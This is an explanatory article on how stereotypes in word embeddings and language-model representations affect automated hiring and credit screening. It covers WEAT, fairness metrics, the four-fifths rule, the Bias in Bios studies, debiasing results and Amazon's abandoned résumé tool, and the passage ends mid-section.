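# Stereotypes in learned representations and their effect on automated hiring and credit decisions

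## How text becomes numbers and numbers become screening decisions

Automated screening uses software to sort applications for jobs, loans and similar goods before a person reviews them, or instead of that review. An employer with three thousand applicants for one post may have a program rank the résumés and send the top three hundred to a recruiter. A lender may have a program estimate how likely each applicant is to repay. If an application contains text, the program has to turn it into numbers. The numbers that a model computes to stand for a word, a document or a person are called a *representation*. Most representations now in use come from models trained on very large collections of human writing, such as news archives, encyclopedias and web pages.

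In the second half of the 2010s, researchers showed that the representations models learn from human writing contain stereotypes found in that writing. This finding does not settle whether those stereotypes change who gets an interview or a loan. Several steps of computation lie between the representation of the word "nurse" and the rejection of an applicant, and any of them can weaken, strengthen or remove an association.

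### From word counts to vectors

The simplest way to represent a document is to count its words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, every résumé becomes a list of 50,000 counts, almost all of them zero. This method treats each word as unrelated to every other, so "attorney" in a résumé does not match "lawyer" in a job advertisement.

To capture relatedness, one can describe a word by the words that appear near it. Suppose that in some small collection of text "nurse" occurs four times near "hospital", three times near "shift" and never near "bridge", which gives the list (4, 3, 0). Suppose "surgeon" has (3, 4, 0) and "engineer" has (0, 3, 4). Each list is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. Words with similar neighbours have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between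 two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. All three vectors in the example have length 5. For "nurse" and "surgeon" the formula gives (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96, and for "nurse" and "engineer" it gives (0 + 9 + 0)/25 = 0.36. The measure runs from -1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. A vector's length doesn't affect the measure, so a word with the counts (8, 6, 0) would get the same scores as "nurse".

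Practical systems compress this information. Programs such as word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, start by giving every word a short random vector. They then run through the text, gradually adjusting each word's vector so that it better predicts the surrounding words. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. A vector that represents text in this way is called an *embedding*. One well-known set of embeddings, made from Google News articles, covers 3 million English words and phrases with 300 numbers each. The information lies in the distances and directions between vectors, and no one assigned a meaning to any of the individual numbers. Some directions correspond to recognisable relations. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

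*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that counting how often "nurse" appears beside "male" or "female" fails to reveal gender stereotypes, because writers mention what they think unusual. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so by raw counts nurses would look more male than quarterbacks. An embedding draws on all the contexts in which "nurse" appears, and it places the word closer to "female".

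Applications are documents, so a system also needs a way to represent a whole text. The crudest method is to average the vectors of its words. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, represent the job title "construction worker" as the average of the vectors for its two words, and the same method works for a 400-word résumé. Averaging discards word order and dilutes the effect of each word. If two such résumés differ only in the first name, their averages differ by one four-hundredth of the distance between the two names' vectors.

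Newer models compute a fresh vector for each word from the words around it, so "charge" gets different vectors in "charge nurse" and "criminal charge". BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example. The vector for the whole document is either the average of the word vectors or the vector at a special position that the model uses to summarise the text. A name at the top of a résumé can alter the vectors of every word below it, so the dilution argument no longer applies. Developers usually build such models in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns from general text, typically by predicting missing or following words. In *fine-tuning*, it learns one task, such as sorting applications, from a much smaller set of labelled examples.

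### Stereotypes in the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the Google News embedding, partly because text by professional journalists might be expected to show little gender bias. They ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she". "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were nearest to "she", and "maestro", "skipper", "philosopher" and "captain" were among those nearest to "he". They then asked ten US crowd workers per occupation whether the job was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. These ratings correlated moderately, at 0.51, with the occupations' positions in the embedding. A second embedding, trained on web pages with a different algorithm, ordered the occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two, so the pattern held across two text collections and two algorithms.

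The analogy in the title came from the same geometry. The researchers had the computer generate 150 pairs of words that differ roughly as "she" differs from "he", and again had ten people judge each pair. At least half of the judges found a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, such as sewing and carpentry or nurse and surgeon, and at least half considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king. The stereotyped pairs were a minority, but a large one for a tool that developers were then building into search engines and résumé parsers.

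Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how far occupations lean towards one gender. For 327 occupations, the mean absolute cosine between the word and a general gender direction was 0.08, which they regard as substantial. However, two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of nearly 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only a little more than chance would produce. The striking examples are the occupations at the extremes.

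The finding on *indirect* bias in "Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" is more relevant to screening. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of the three words refers to a gender. The paper attributes 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction that the two words share. A hobby on a résumé can therefore bring gender into a calculation even after someone has removed every name and pronoun. A feature that reveals group membership without stating it is called a *proxy*.

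Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a repair that later work often borrows or adapts. They used ten word pairs, such as she/he and daughter/son, to find the gender direction, then removed the part of the vector along that direction from each word that should be gender-neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she". They tested the repaired embedding with crowd ratings and standard language benchmarks, but not in a hiring system.

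*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) introduced the most widely used measure of such associations, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do, and many are faster when male names are paired with career words and female names with family words. WEAT replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors. Using an embedding trained only on a standard collection of web text, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of the known human results, including the harmless preference for flowers but also associations of African American names with unpleasant words and of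 women with the family and the arts.

WEAT needs four lists of words. Two hold the targets, *X* and *Y*, for instance stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. The other two hold the attributes, *A* and *B*, for instance male words such as "he" and "man" and female words such as "she" and "woman". Each target word *w* first gets an association score, which is its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average cosine similarity to the female words:

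$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The effect size *d* compares the two sets of targets and divides by the standard deviation of the scores over all target words:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} s(x, A, B) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y, A, B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w, A, B)}$$

Suppose "engineer" has an association score of +0.15 and "surgeon" +0.05, while "nurse" has -0.15 and "librarian" -0.05. The first pair averages +0.10 and the second -0.10, a difference of 0.20. The four scores have a sample standard deviation of about 0.129, so *d* is 0.20/0.129, or about 1.55. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.8 large.

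A permutation test accompanies the effect size. It reshuffles the target words between *X* and *Y* and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so even the most extreme split has a one in six chance of arising at random. Eight words on each side allow 12,870 splits, which makes the test more informative. The effect size *d* is measured in units of the spread among the words' scores, so if all four scores were ten times smaller, at ±0.015 and ±0.005, *d* would still be 1.55. A large *d* therefore shows that the two sets of words separate cleanly, but not how much a vector would change an applicant's score.

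WEAT is a *representation-level test*, which papers often call intrinsic. It examines the associations a model holds, apart from any decision. An *outcome-level*, or extrinsic, test looks for differences between groups in a system's decisions or errors. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues observe that WEAT began as an indicator that text carries human associations, and that researchers later began to treat it as a predictor of what applications would do. Their own experiments give reason to doubt that it can be used this way.

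### Three routes into a decision

A representation can enter a screening decision in three ways, and they differ in where the decision rule comes from.

The oldest arrangement feeds the representation into a trained classifier. The developer collects past applications with a label for each, such as "hired" or "repaid", and a learning program finds a weight for every number in the vector. To score a new applicant, the classifier multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. (Larger classifiers repeat this in layers.) Whether the classifier uses a stereotype depends on the labels. If past recruiters favoured men among equally skilled applicants, training will put some weight on the gender direction because that helps the classifier reproduce their choices. Weighting that direction does not improve accuracy if the labels are unrelated to gender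 once skills are taken into account, so even an embedding full of stereotypes may produce decisions with little trace of them. In fine-tuning, the labels also change the representation itself, because training adjusts the model's vectors along with the classifier's weights.

A ranking system can work without labels by computing one vector for the job description and one for each résumé, then sorting the résumés by their cosine similarity to the job description, highest first. Because there is no training step that might discount irrelevant directions, every part of the vector counts in proportion to its size. Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical search for a computer science doctoral student in a university directory, where 127 pages differ only in the students' names. Because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search would rank John's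 page above Mary's.

In the third route, an employer or lender asks a large language model to decide. A hiring prompt contains the job description, the résumé and an instruction to answer yes or no, or to give a score out of ten. The model converts this text into vectors, transforms them through many layers and produces a probability for each possible next word, which it uses to generate the answer. The same network contains both the representation and the decision rule, so an auditor has no separate set of hiring weights to examine. Developers have usually also trained these models to follow instructions and avoid discriminatory replies. As a result, an association found in the model's vectors may never affect its answers, and the training may even bias the answers in the opposite direction.

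### What has to hold for a stereotype to change an outcome

On any of these routes, a stereotype changes who is selected only if four things are true together.

For a stereotype to affect a decision through a learned representation, the representation must contain the stereotype, and the stereotype must be relevant to that decision. An embedding that associates women with the arts and men with mathematics could affect the screening of engineers but not affect the choice between two applicants for a warehouse job.

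A learned stereotype can affect a decision only if something in the application triggers it. The most obvious cue is a first name, but pronouns in a reference letter, a women's college, a church, a sports club or a postal code can also be cues, and they remain after the name is removed. A loan file that consists of income, debt and payment history has less text that could trigger a stereotype, although the figures themselves may act as proxies for group membership.

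For the cue to affect the decision, the decision rule must also give weight to the part of the representation that the cue changed. A classifier may have learned to give that part almost no weight. A ranking by cosine similarity cannot learn to ignore it, but the similarity barely changes if the cue shifts the résumé's vector in a direction unrelated to the job description.

Finally, the shift in the score changes decisions only if it moves some applicants across a cut-off. Most applicants score too far from the cut-off for a small shift to matter. Someone ranked at the bottom of the list would be rejected anyway, and the best candidate may still get the interview with a slightly lower score.

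The effect of this last step can be calculated. Suppose that two groups' scores follow the same normal distribution and that the employer interviews everyone above the cut-off for the top 10%, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If a stereotype lowers every score in one group by 0.1 standard deviations, members of that group get an interview only if they would otherwise have scored more than 1.38 standard deviations above the mean, and about 8.4% of them do. If it lowers the scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the share drops to about 6.9%. In a group of 1,000, the larger reduction means that 31 people lose an interview, nearly a third of the 100 who would otherwise have got one.

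How selective the employer is matters as much as the size of the shift. With the same reduction of 0.2 standard deviations, an employer who interviews the top half would take 42% of the affected group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.84. An employer who takes the top 1% would take 0.58% and 1%, a ratio of 0.58. Online postings that draw thousands of applicants for a handful of interviews are closer to the second case. These figures assume a fixed cut-off. If the number of interviews is fixed instead and the groups are of equal size, the cut-off drops slightly and the unaffected group gains the places the other loses. With a shift of 0.2 and 10% of all applicants interviewed, the employer would take 11.7% of the unaffected group and 8.3% of the affected group, which leaves the ratio at about 0.7.

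### The four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom an employer or lender advances, hires or approves. In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for comparing these rates. A selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". In the example with the top 10%, the smaller shift gives a ratio of 0.84, which passes, while the larger gives 0.69, which fails. A shift of about 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect by the standards of most social science, is enough to bring the ratio down to four-fifths.

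The rule has exceptions. A ratio above four-fifths may still amount to adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, so a ratio of 0.84 would not necessarily protect a company that screens a hundred thousand people. A ratio below four-fifths may not indicate adverse impact when the numbers are small. If an employer hires two of ten men and one of ten women, the ratio is 0.5, but hiring one more woman would have closed the gap. Regulators also begin with the selection process as a whole, and if it shows no adverse impact, they will not usually examine one component, such as a screening program, by itself.

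In 2023, the EEOC's technical assistance document *Title VII and AI* confirmed that the agency considered these requirements relevant to selection tools that use AI. Their legal standing has since weakened. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind them, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring their selection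 tools. Title VII also still contains the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added in 1991. None of this affects the ratio's use as a measure of how far apart two selection rates are.

### Measuring errors as well as rates

Unlike selection rates, several other measures account for who was qualified. A hypothetical example shows how these measures relate. A program screens 100 men and 100 women, and 50 people in each group could do the job well.

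| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed on | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Unqualified, passed on | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, here 50% minus 35%, or 15 percentage points. The four-fifths rule instead divides the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.70.

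The *true positive rate gap* is the difference between two groups in how often a program recognises people who truly belong to a class, such as qualified applicants. If it finds 80% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women, the gap is 20 points. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call a hiring system unfair if it fails in this way, accidentally rejecting more qualified women than qualified men.

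The *equalized odds gap* covers both kinds of error, comparing people with the same true outcome. Here it includes the 20-point gap among the qualified and the 10-point gap among the unqualified, where the program wrongly advances twice as many men as women. Some researchers report the larger of the two figures and others report an average, so readers need to check which one each paper uses before comparing results.

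These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose instead that 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and that the program selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups. The equalized odds gap is zero, but the program selects 52 men and 38 women. That is a demographic parity gap of 14 points and a ratio of 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. Whether this is discrimination depends on why fewer of the women count as qualified and who defined "qualified".

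The measures also require different data. Selection rates require only a record of decisions and group membership. The true positive rate and equalized odds also require knowing which rejected applicants would have done well, which employers almost never find out. Lenders have the same problem because they can't observe whether an applicant they refused would have repaid the loan. Studies that report these two measures therefore tend to use datasets in which the right answer is known for another reason, such as biographies that state the subject's occupation.

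### The paired test

Researchers can look for discrimination without knowing who is qualified by submitting applications that differ only in a cue to group membership and comparing the responses. Economists and civil rights groups used this method on people long before anyone applied it to software. The best-known example is the field experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, randomly giving each either a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, or a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.67. Because the names were assigned at random, differences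 in skill or experience could not explain the gap.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés, because identical ones would have revealed the experiment, so their comparison held only on average over thousands of résumés. Researchers can test screening software more strictly with a *paired test*, in which they submit the same application twice and change only the name or some other cue. Any difference in the score is the effect of that cue on that application, apart from the random variation that some language models show between identical runs, which researchers can average out by repeating the test.

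The method's limits with people also apply to machines. A name indicates more than race or gender. Employers who read "Lakisha" may have inferred something about social class, and a model trained on human text may have learned the same association. Pairs of scores also don't show how many decisions would change, because that depends on the cut-off and the scores of the competing applicants. And a paired test detects only the effect of the cue that the researcher varies. Both copies of the résumé list the same college, clubs and address, so a program that marked down every graduate of a women's college would treat the two copies alike and pass.

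## Predicting occupations from biographies with names and pronouns removed

Employers who want to keep gender out of a decision often start by removing names from applications. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues tested how well this works when a program reads the text. They chose a task that online recruiters face, identifying a person's occupation from their web page.

The researchers searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The median length was 72 words and punctuation marks. They took each person's occupation from the first sentence and gender from the pronouns. They then deleted the first sentence, so that a classifier had to infer "nurse" from, for example,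 a degree and some years of experience in patient support and diabetes.

The researchers compared three representations of each biography. A *bag of words* records only which words occur, with a 1 or a 0 for every word in the vocabulary. The second is the average of the biography's word embeddings, taken from fastText, a ready-made set of vectors trained on other Common Crawl pages. The third feeds the same embeddings into a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order and learns how much weight to give each one. They trained every classifier twice, once on the full text and once after deleting the subject's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs".

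### Gaps that follow the share of women

For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted the true positive rate for men from the rate for women. With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of -16.5 percentage points. The gaps tended to favour whichever gender was the majority in an occupation. The first two columns of figures below show how closely the gap followed an occupation's share of women.

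| Representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, names and pronouns removed | Predictions changed by swapping gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

Removing names and pronouns narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but some occupations still had very large gaps. The correlations don't measure how much the gaps shrank, because halving every gap would leave a correlation the same.

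The last column comes from a paired test on the full-text classifiers, in which the researchers removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". Some of the changed predictions reflect recognisable stereotypes. Among people whose occupation the bag-of-words classifier identified correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% of the female rappers as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys.

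### The words that remain

To test whether the stripped biographies still revealed gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict it. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so occupation could not help the classifiers predict gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

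The network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The network that predicted occupations also used these obvious proxies for gender, and it gave "women" more weight in every occupation when trained on stripped text than when trained on full text. This evidence is only suggestive, because the weights show how much a word contributes to the network's summary of a biography, but not which occupation it counts towards. "Women" also had some weight in occupations with little or no gap.

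Removing more words from the biographies would not solve the problem, because many words correlate slightly with gender and some of them also describe the work. If female physicians mention paediatrics more often than male physicians do, for example, the word is a clue to gender but also describes what the physician does.

*Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, De-Arteaga, Mackey and Kalai, 2021) found a disparity among women in the same occupation, which comparing men with women misses. The researchers trained a model to estimate from a stripped biography how likely its subject was to have been called "she", then compared women within each occupation. In male-dominated occupations, the occupation classifiers favoured women whose biographies read more like the men's. This disparity often persisted in classifiers corrected to narrow the gap in true positive rates between men and women. Corrections applied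 to the scores after training did not reduce it, because they preserved the order of the women's scores.

### What the labels contribute and what the embeddings contribute

The bag-of-words classifier is the most relevant to whether stereotypes in a learned representation change outcomes. It uses no pre-trained embedding, so a test such as WEAT would have nothing to measure. Yet its gender gaps follow the share of women in each occupation about as closely as those of the two classifiers built on fastText, so the labelled biographies alone can produce the pattern.

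*Balancing the Scales* (2024) tabulates a copy of the data with 1,972 female and 11,301 male surgeons, and 19,579 female and 18,986 male physicians. That is 0.10 surgeons per physician among the women and 0.60 among the men. Suppose the rest of a biography's text is four times as likely to appear in a surgeon's biography as in a physician's, for both men and women. The odds that its subject is a surgeon are then 2.4 to 1 if the text contains "he" and 0.4 to 1 if it contains "she". A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will label the man a surgeon and the woman a physician, solely because the ratio of surgeons to physicians in its training data differs by gender.

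The embeddings still matter. Swapping gender words changed more than twice as many predictions with averaged embeddings as with the bag of words, although the recurrent network used the same embeddings and its predictions changed the least. De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the network they had trained on stripped biographies on full ones. It gave "she" a great deal of weight, even though the word was absent from its training biographies. They attribute this to the embeddings, which let a network respond to a new word based on its position among known ones. A bag-of-words classifier has no weight for a word that was absent from its training data. An employer who deletes pronouns from the training data but not from incoming applications would therefore face this effect only if the classifier uses embeddings.

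In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) changed only the classifier's embeddings. With ordinary embeddings, a similar recurrent network had an average true positive rate gap of 9.1 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when they applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method, which removes the gender direction only from words that ought to be neutral.

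Prost and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography and whose slight gender leanings together obscure the few words that state gender outright. The repair removed those leanings but left "he" and "she" unchanged, which made gender easier to detect. When they instead removed the gender direction from every word and gave pairs such as "he" and "she" a single shared vector, the gap fell to 6.9 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Deleting the gender words reduced the gap to 7.0 points but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The difference between 6.9 and 7.0 means little, because the paper gives one figure per method and no range across training runs. The increase to 11.9 under the first repair is more striking, because a method aimed at stereotypes in the representation made the decisions more unequal.

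The pattern can also arise without labelled data. Other researchers fine-tune language models on these biographies. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) instead asked four open models to name the occupation, without fine-tuning them. They took 270 biographies per occupation, half about women, with names and pronouns blanked out, and inserted each of 470 first names in turn. This made a paired test with over 3.5 million prompts per model.

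The models identified people's occupations correctly more often when the name fitted the occupation's usual gender. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the correlation between how female a name is and how often the model identified the occupation correctly was 0.68 for dietitians and -0.55 for pastors. A person who had written a book of sports-themed devotions was classified as a pastor under the names Luis and Logan, but as a journalist under Alejandra and Margarete. The models had not been trained on the labelled task, so the association must have come from their general training, which may well have included some of the same web pages.

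An and colleagues also measured how far each name's vector leaned towards "female" inside the model, and whether that lean predicted the probability of the correct occupation. Across occupations, this measure correlated moderately with the disparity in outcomes (rank correlations were 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral). But it missed disparities for nurses and journalists, and falsely indicated them for physicians and accountants. An auditor could use such a measure to decide which occupations to examine first, but not to rule out disparities in a system.

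Two re-analyses from 2026 show that the size of the measured gender gap depends heavily on the outcome measure. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama 3.1 named the right occupation for 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men, a 7.2-point advantage for women. The root mean square of the gaps across occupations, which stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, was 28.5 points. Five existing debiasing methods left it between 25.9 and 30.4 points. The test used a reduced version of the dataset, and the small number of biographies in rarer occupations may have inflated the root mean square.

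*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) prompted 16 small open models with 30,000 biographies and compared the occupations they predicted for men and for women. It measured the gap between the two groups as the share of one group's predictions that would have to change for the two distributions to match. One model had a gap of 28.3% and an accuracy of 47.1%, and another had a gap of 13.3% and an accuracy of 28.7%. The smaller gap does not make the second model fairer in any useful sense, because a classifier that made no mistakes would have a gap of about 23%. That is how much the true occupations of the men and women in the data differ, by the counts in *Balancing the Scales*.

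### How an imbalance compounds

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if women are a minority in an occupation and a classifier recognises them less often than men, they will be a smaller minority among the people it recognises correctly. Let *p* be women's share of the occupation, and let *t*<sub>w</sub> and *t*<sub>m</sub> be the true positive rates for women and men. Women's share of those correctly recognised is

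$$p' = \frac{p\,t_w}{p\,t_w + (1-p)\,t_m}$$

If $t_w < t_m$, the denominator is greater than $p\,t_w + (1-p)\,t_w = t_w$, and so $p' < p\,t_w / t_w = p$.

Suppose 15 of 100 surgeons are women, and a classifier's true positive rates are 0.55 for women and 0.70 for men. On average, it correctly identifies 8.25 women and 59.5 men, so women make up 12.2% of the surgeons it correctly identifies. In the actual test data, women were 14.6% of the surgeons and 11.6% of those the bag-of-words classifier correctly identified.

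One round makes a small difference, but each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by the same factor, here 0.79. If the surgeons found in one round were the only candidates in the next and the rates stayed fixed, women's share would drop to 5% after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds with the recurrent network's results, letting the gap widen as women's share fell, in line with the pattern across occupations. The imbalances grew steadily. However, the simulation adds no new candidates, while real professions take in graduates every year. The theorem also leaves out false positives, which would appear on a recruiter's list too.

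Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a feedback loop in which they repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had completed from the opening words of real ones. After each round, they tested whether it could distinguish a person's real occupation from a similar one, such as nurse from physician. The aggregate gender gap rose from 13.2 to 20.4 by the fourth round and stood at 19.4 after the fifth, while accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 77.4%. However, when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and returned to 13.5 by the fifth, when accuracy was down to 71.7%. Such training can therefore amplify the gender gap with little loss of accuracy, but amplification is not inevitable.

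### From occupations to hiring

Predicting an occupation resembles sourcing, the step in which recruiters look for people to contact. If a program labels a female surgeon a physician, she will not appear in a search for surgeons. If only people whose occupation was correctly identified heard about a job, the rates of 54.5% and 71% would give a ratio of 0.77, just under the four-fifths threshold. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) uses the biographies as stand-in candidates for real job advertisements and counts a match as correct when the occupations agree.

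The resemblance weakens after that step. An employer who needs a surgeon chooses among surgeons, and the biographies contain nothing about which surgeon is better. A classifier can also label any number of people as surgeons, so no one loses a place to someone else. The researchers made the task artificially hard by deleting the sentence that names the job, whereas a résumé normally lists job titles. The labels also differ, since *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) lists the target for the biographies as the candidate's occupation, and the target for a large set of résumés from IT firms as whether the candidate was called back. Unlike an occupation, which is a fact about the person, a callback is someone's earlier decision and may reflect prejudice.

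Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known case of a screening program that marked women down. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, says that a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models were trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. They recognised some 50,000 terms from past résumés and rated applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

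Amazon neutralised those terms but could not be sure that the models would not use others, and it had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool's poor performance was also a reason. The sources told Dastin that it often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

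No one has published the size of the penalties, the selection rates for men and women, or how many applicants the tool affected. Dastin also does not report what the models were trained to predict. The surplus of men among past applicants would matter only if women had done worse on that target, or if the target was resemblance to those applicants. It is also unknown whether the models used pre-trained embeddings. A list of 50,000 terms sounds more like a bag of words, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' results show that a bag of words would have been enough to produce gender bias.

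### Removing gender from real résumés

For *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) obtained 709,000 résumés sent to eight US IT firms, with each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the firm called back. This kind of data is missing for Amazon. To keep occupation from revealing gender, they paired 174,000 men with 174,000 women of similar skills, education and experience.

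The study measured how much gender a résumé reveals by how often a classifier could tell which of two résumés, one from a man and one from a woman, was the woman's. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On the matched résumés, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and links reduced this to 0.78, and removing words such as "waitress" and "salesman" reduced it to 0.75. Deleting hobbies made no further difference. A more capable language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped text, so the removals hid gender from it much less effectively.

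Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the words that were most useful for this model's predictions, and compared the effect on gender prediction with the effect on a program that predicted callbacks. Deleting 10,000 words lowered the gender score to 0.72. The screening program lost no accuracy until the gender score fell to about 0.7. Its accuracy then declined, and it was useless after 40,000 deletions, when the gender score was 0.54. The true trade-off may be worse, because they did not retrain the gender model after each deletion, and a retrained model might have predicted gender from words that the old one did not use. But if some callbacks reflected a preference for one gender, the program lost accuracy partly because it could no longer reproduce that preference. The experiment shows how much gender information was available to the screening program, but not whether the program used it to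 favour anyone.

Repairing the embeddings with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues hardly helped here either: the gender score of an embedding-based classifier went from 0.68 to 0.67. The list of informative words suggests that biographies reveal gender through facts about people's lives, few of which are captured by a direction defined by "he" and "she". "Eagle" and "scout" were associated with men, and "hopper", "grace" and "wellesley" with women, presumably because of Eagle Scouts, the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing and Wellesley College.

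Some clues ran against the stereotype, such as the word "married", which pointed to men. In Goizueta Business School's *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, Parasurama suggests that women leave out their families because mentioning one helps men but gets women penalised. A test that checks whether an embedding places family words near female words would misidentify the gender that "married" indicates.

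In *Gendered Language in Resumes* (2021), Parasurama and Sedoc found that women whose résumés departed from the norms of their own gender were less likely to be called back, while men who did the same were not. In male-dominated occupations, Cheng and Mackey's classifiers instead favoured women who wrote more like men. A screening program trained on the callbacks that Parasurama and Sedoc studied could therefore learn to penalise the women whom an occupation classifier would recognise most easily.

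## Whether association scores in word embeddings track errors in applications

Computing a WEAT score requires only an embedding and four lists of words, while an outcome-level test requires a finished system and a set of cases with known answers, sorted by group. This helps explain why researchers began to use WEAT as a proxy for outcomes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its adaptation to whole sentences. They tested whether a lower score makes an application fairer because they knew of no study that had checked.

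### Turning a stereotype up and down

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained an embedding, measured its WEAT score, built an application on it, and measured how much worse the application performed for one group than for another. They then made the embedding more or less stereotyped and repeated both measurements. If WEAT predicts outcomes, the performance gap should rise and fall with the WEAT score.

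The researchers altered the embeddings in two ways. First, they rebalanced the text before training, deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken a stereotype or "He was a talented housekeeper" to strengthen it. Second, they moved the trained vectors with an algorithm designed to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. To weaken the stereotype, they listed "she" and "analyst" as synonyms and "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms. To strengthen it, they swapped the synonyms and antonyms.

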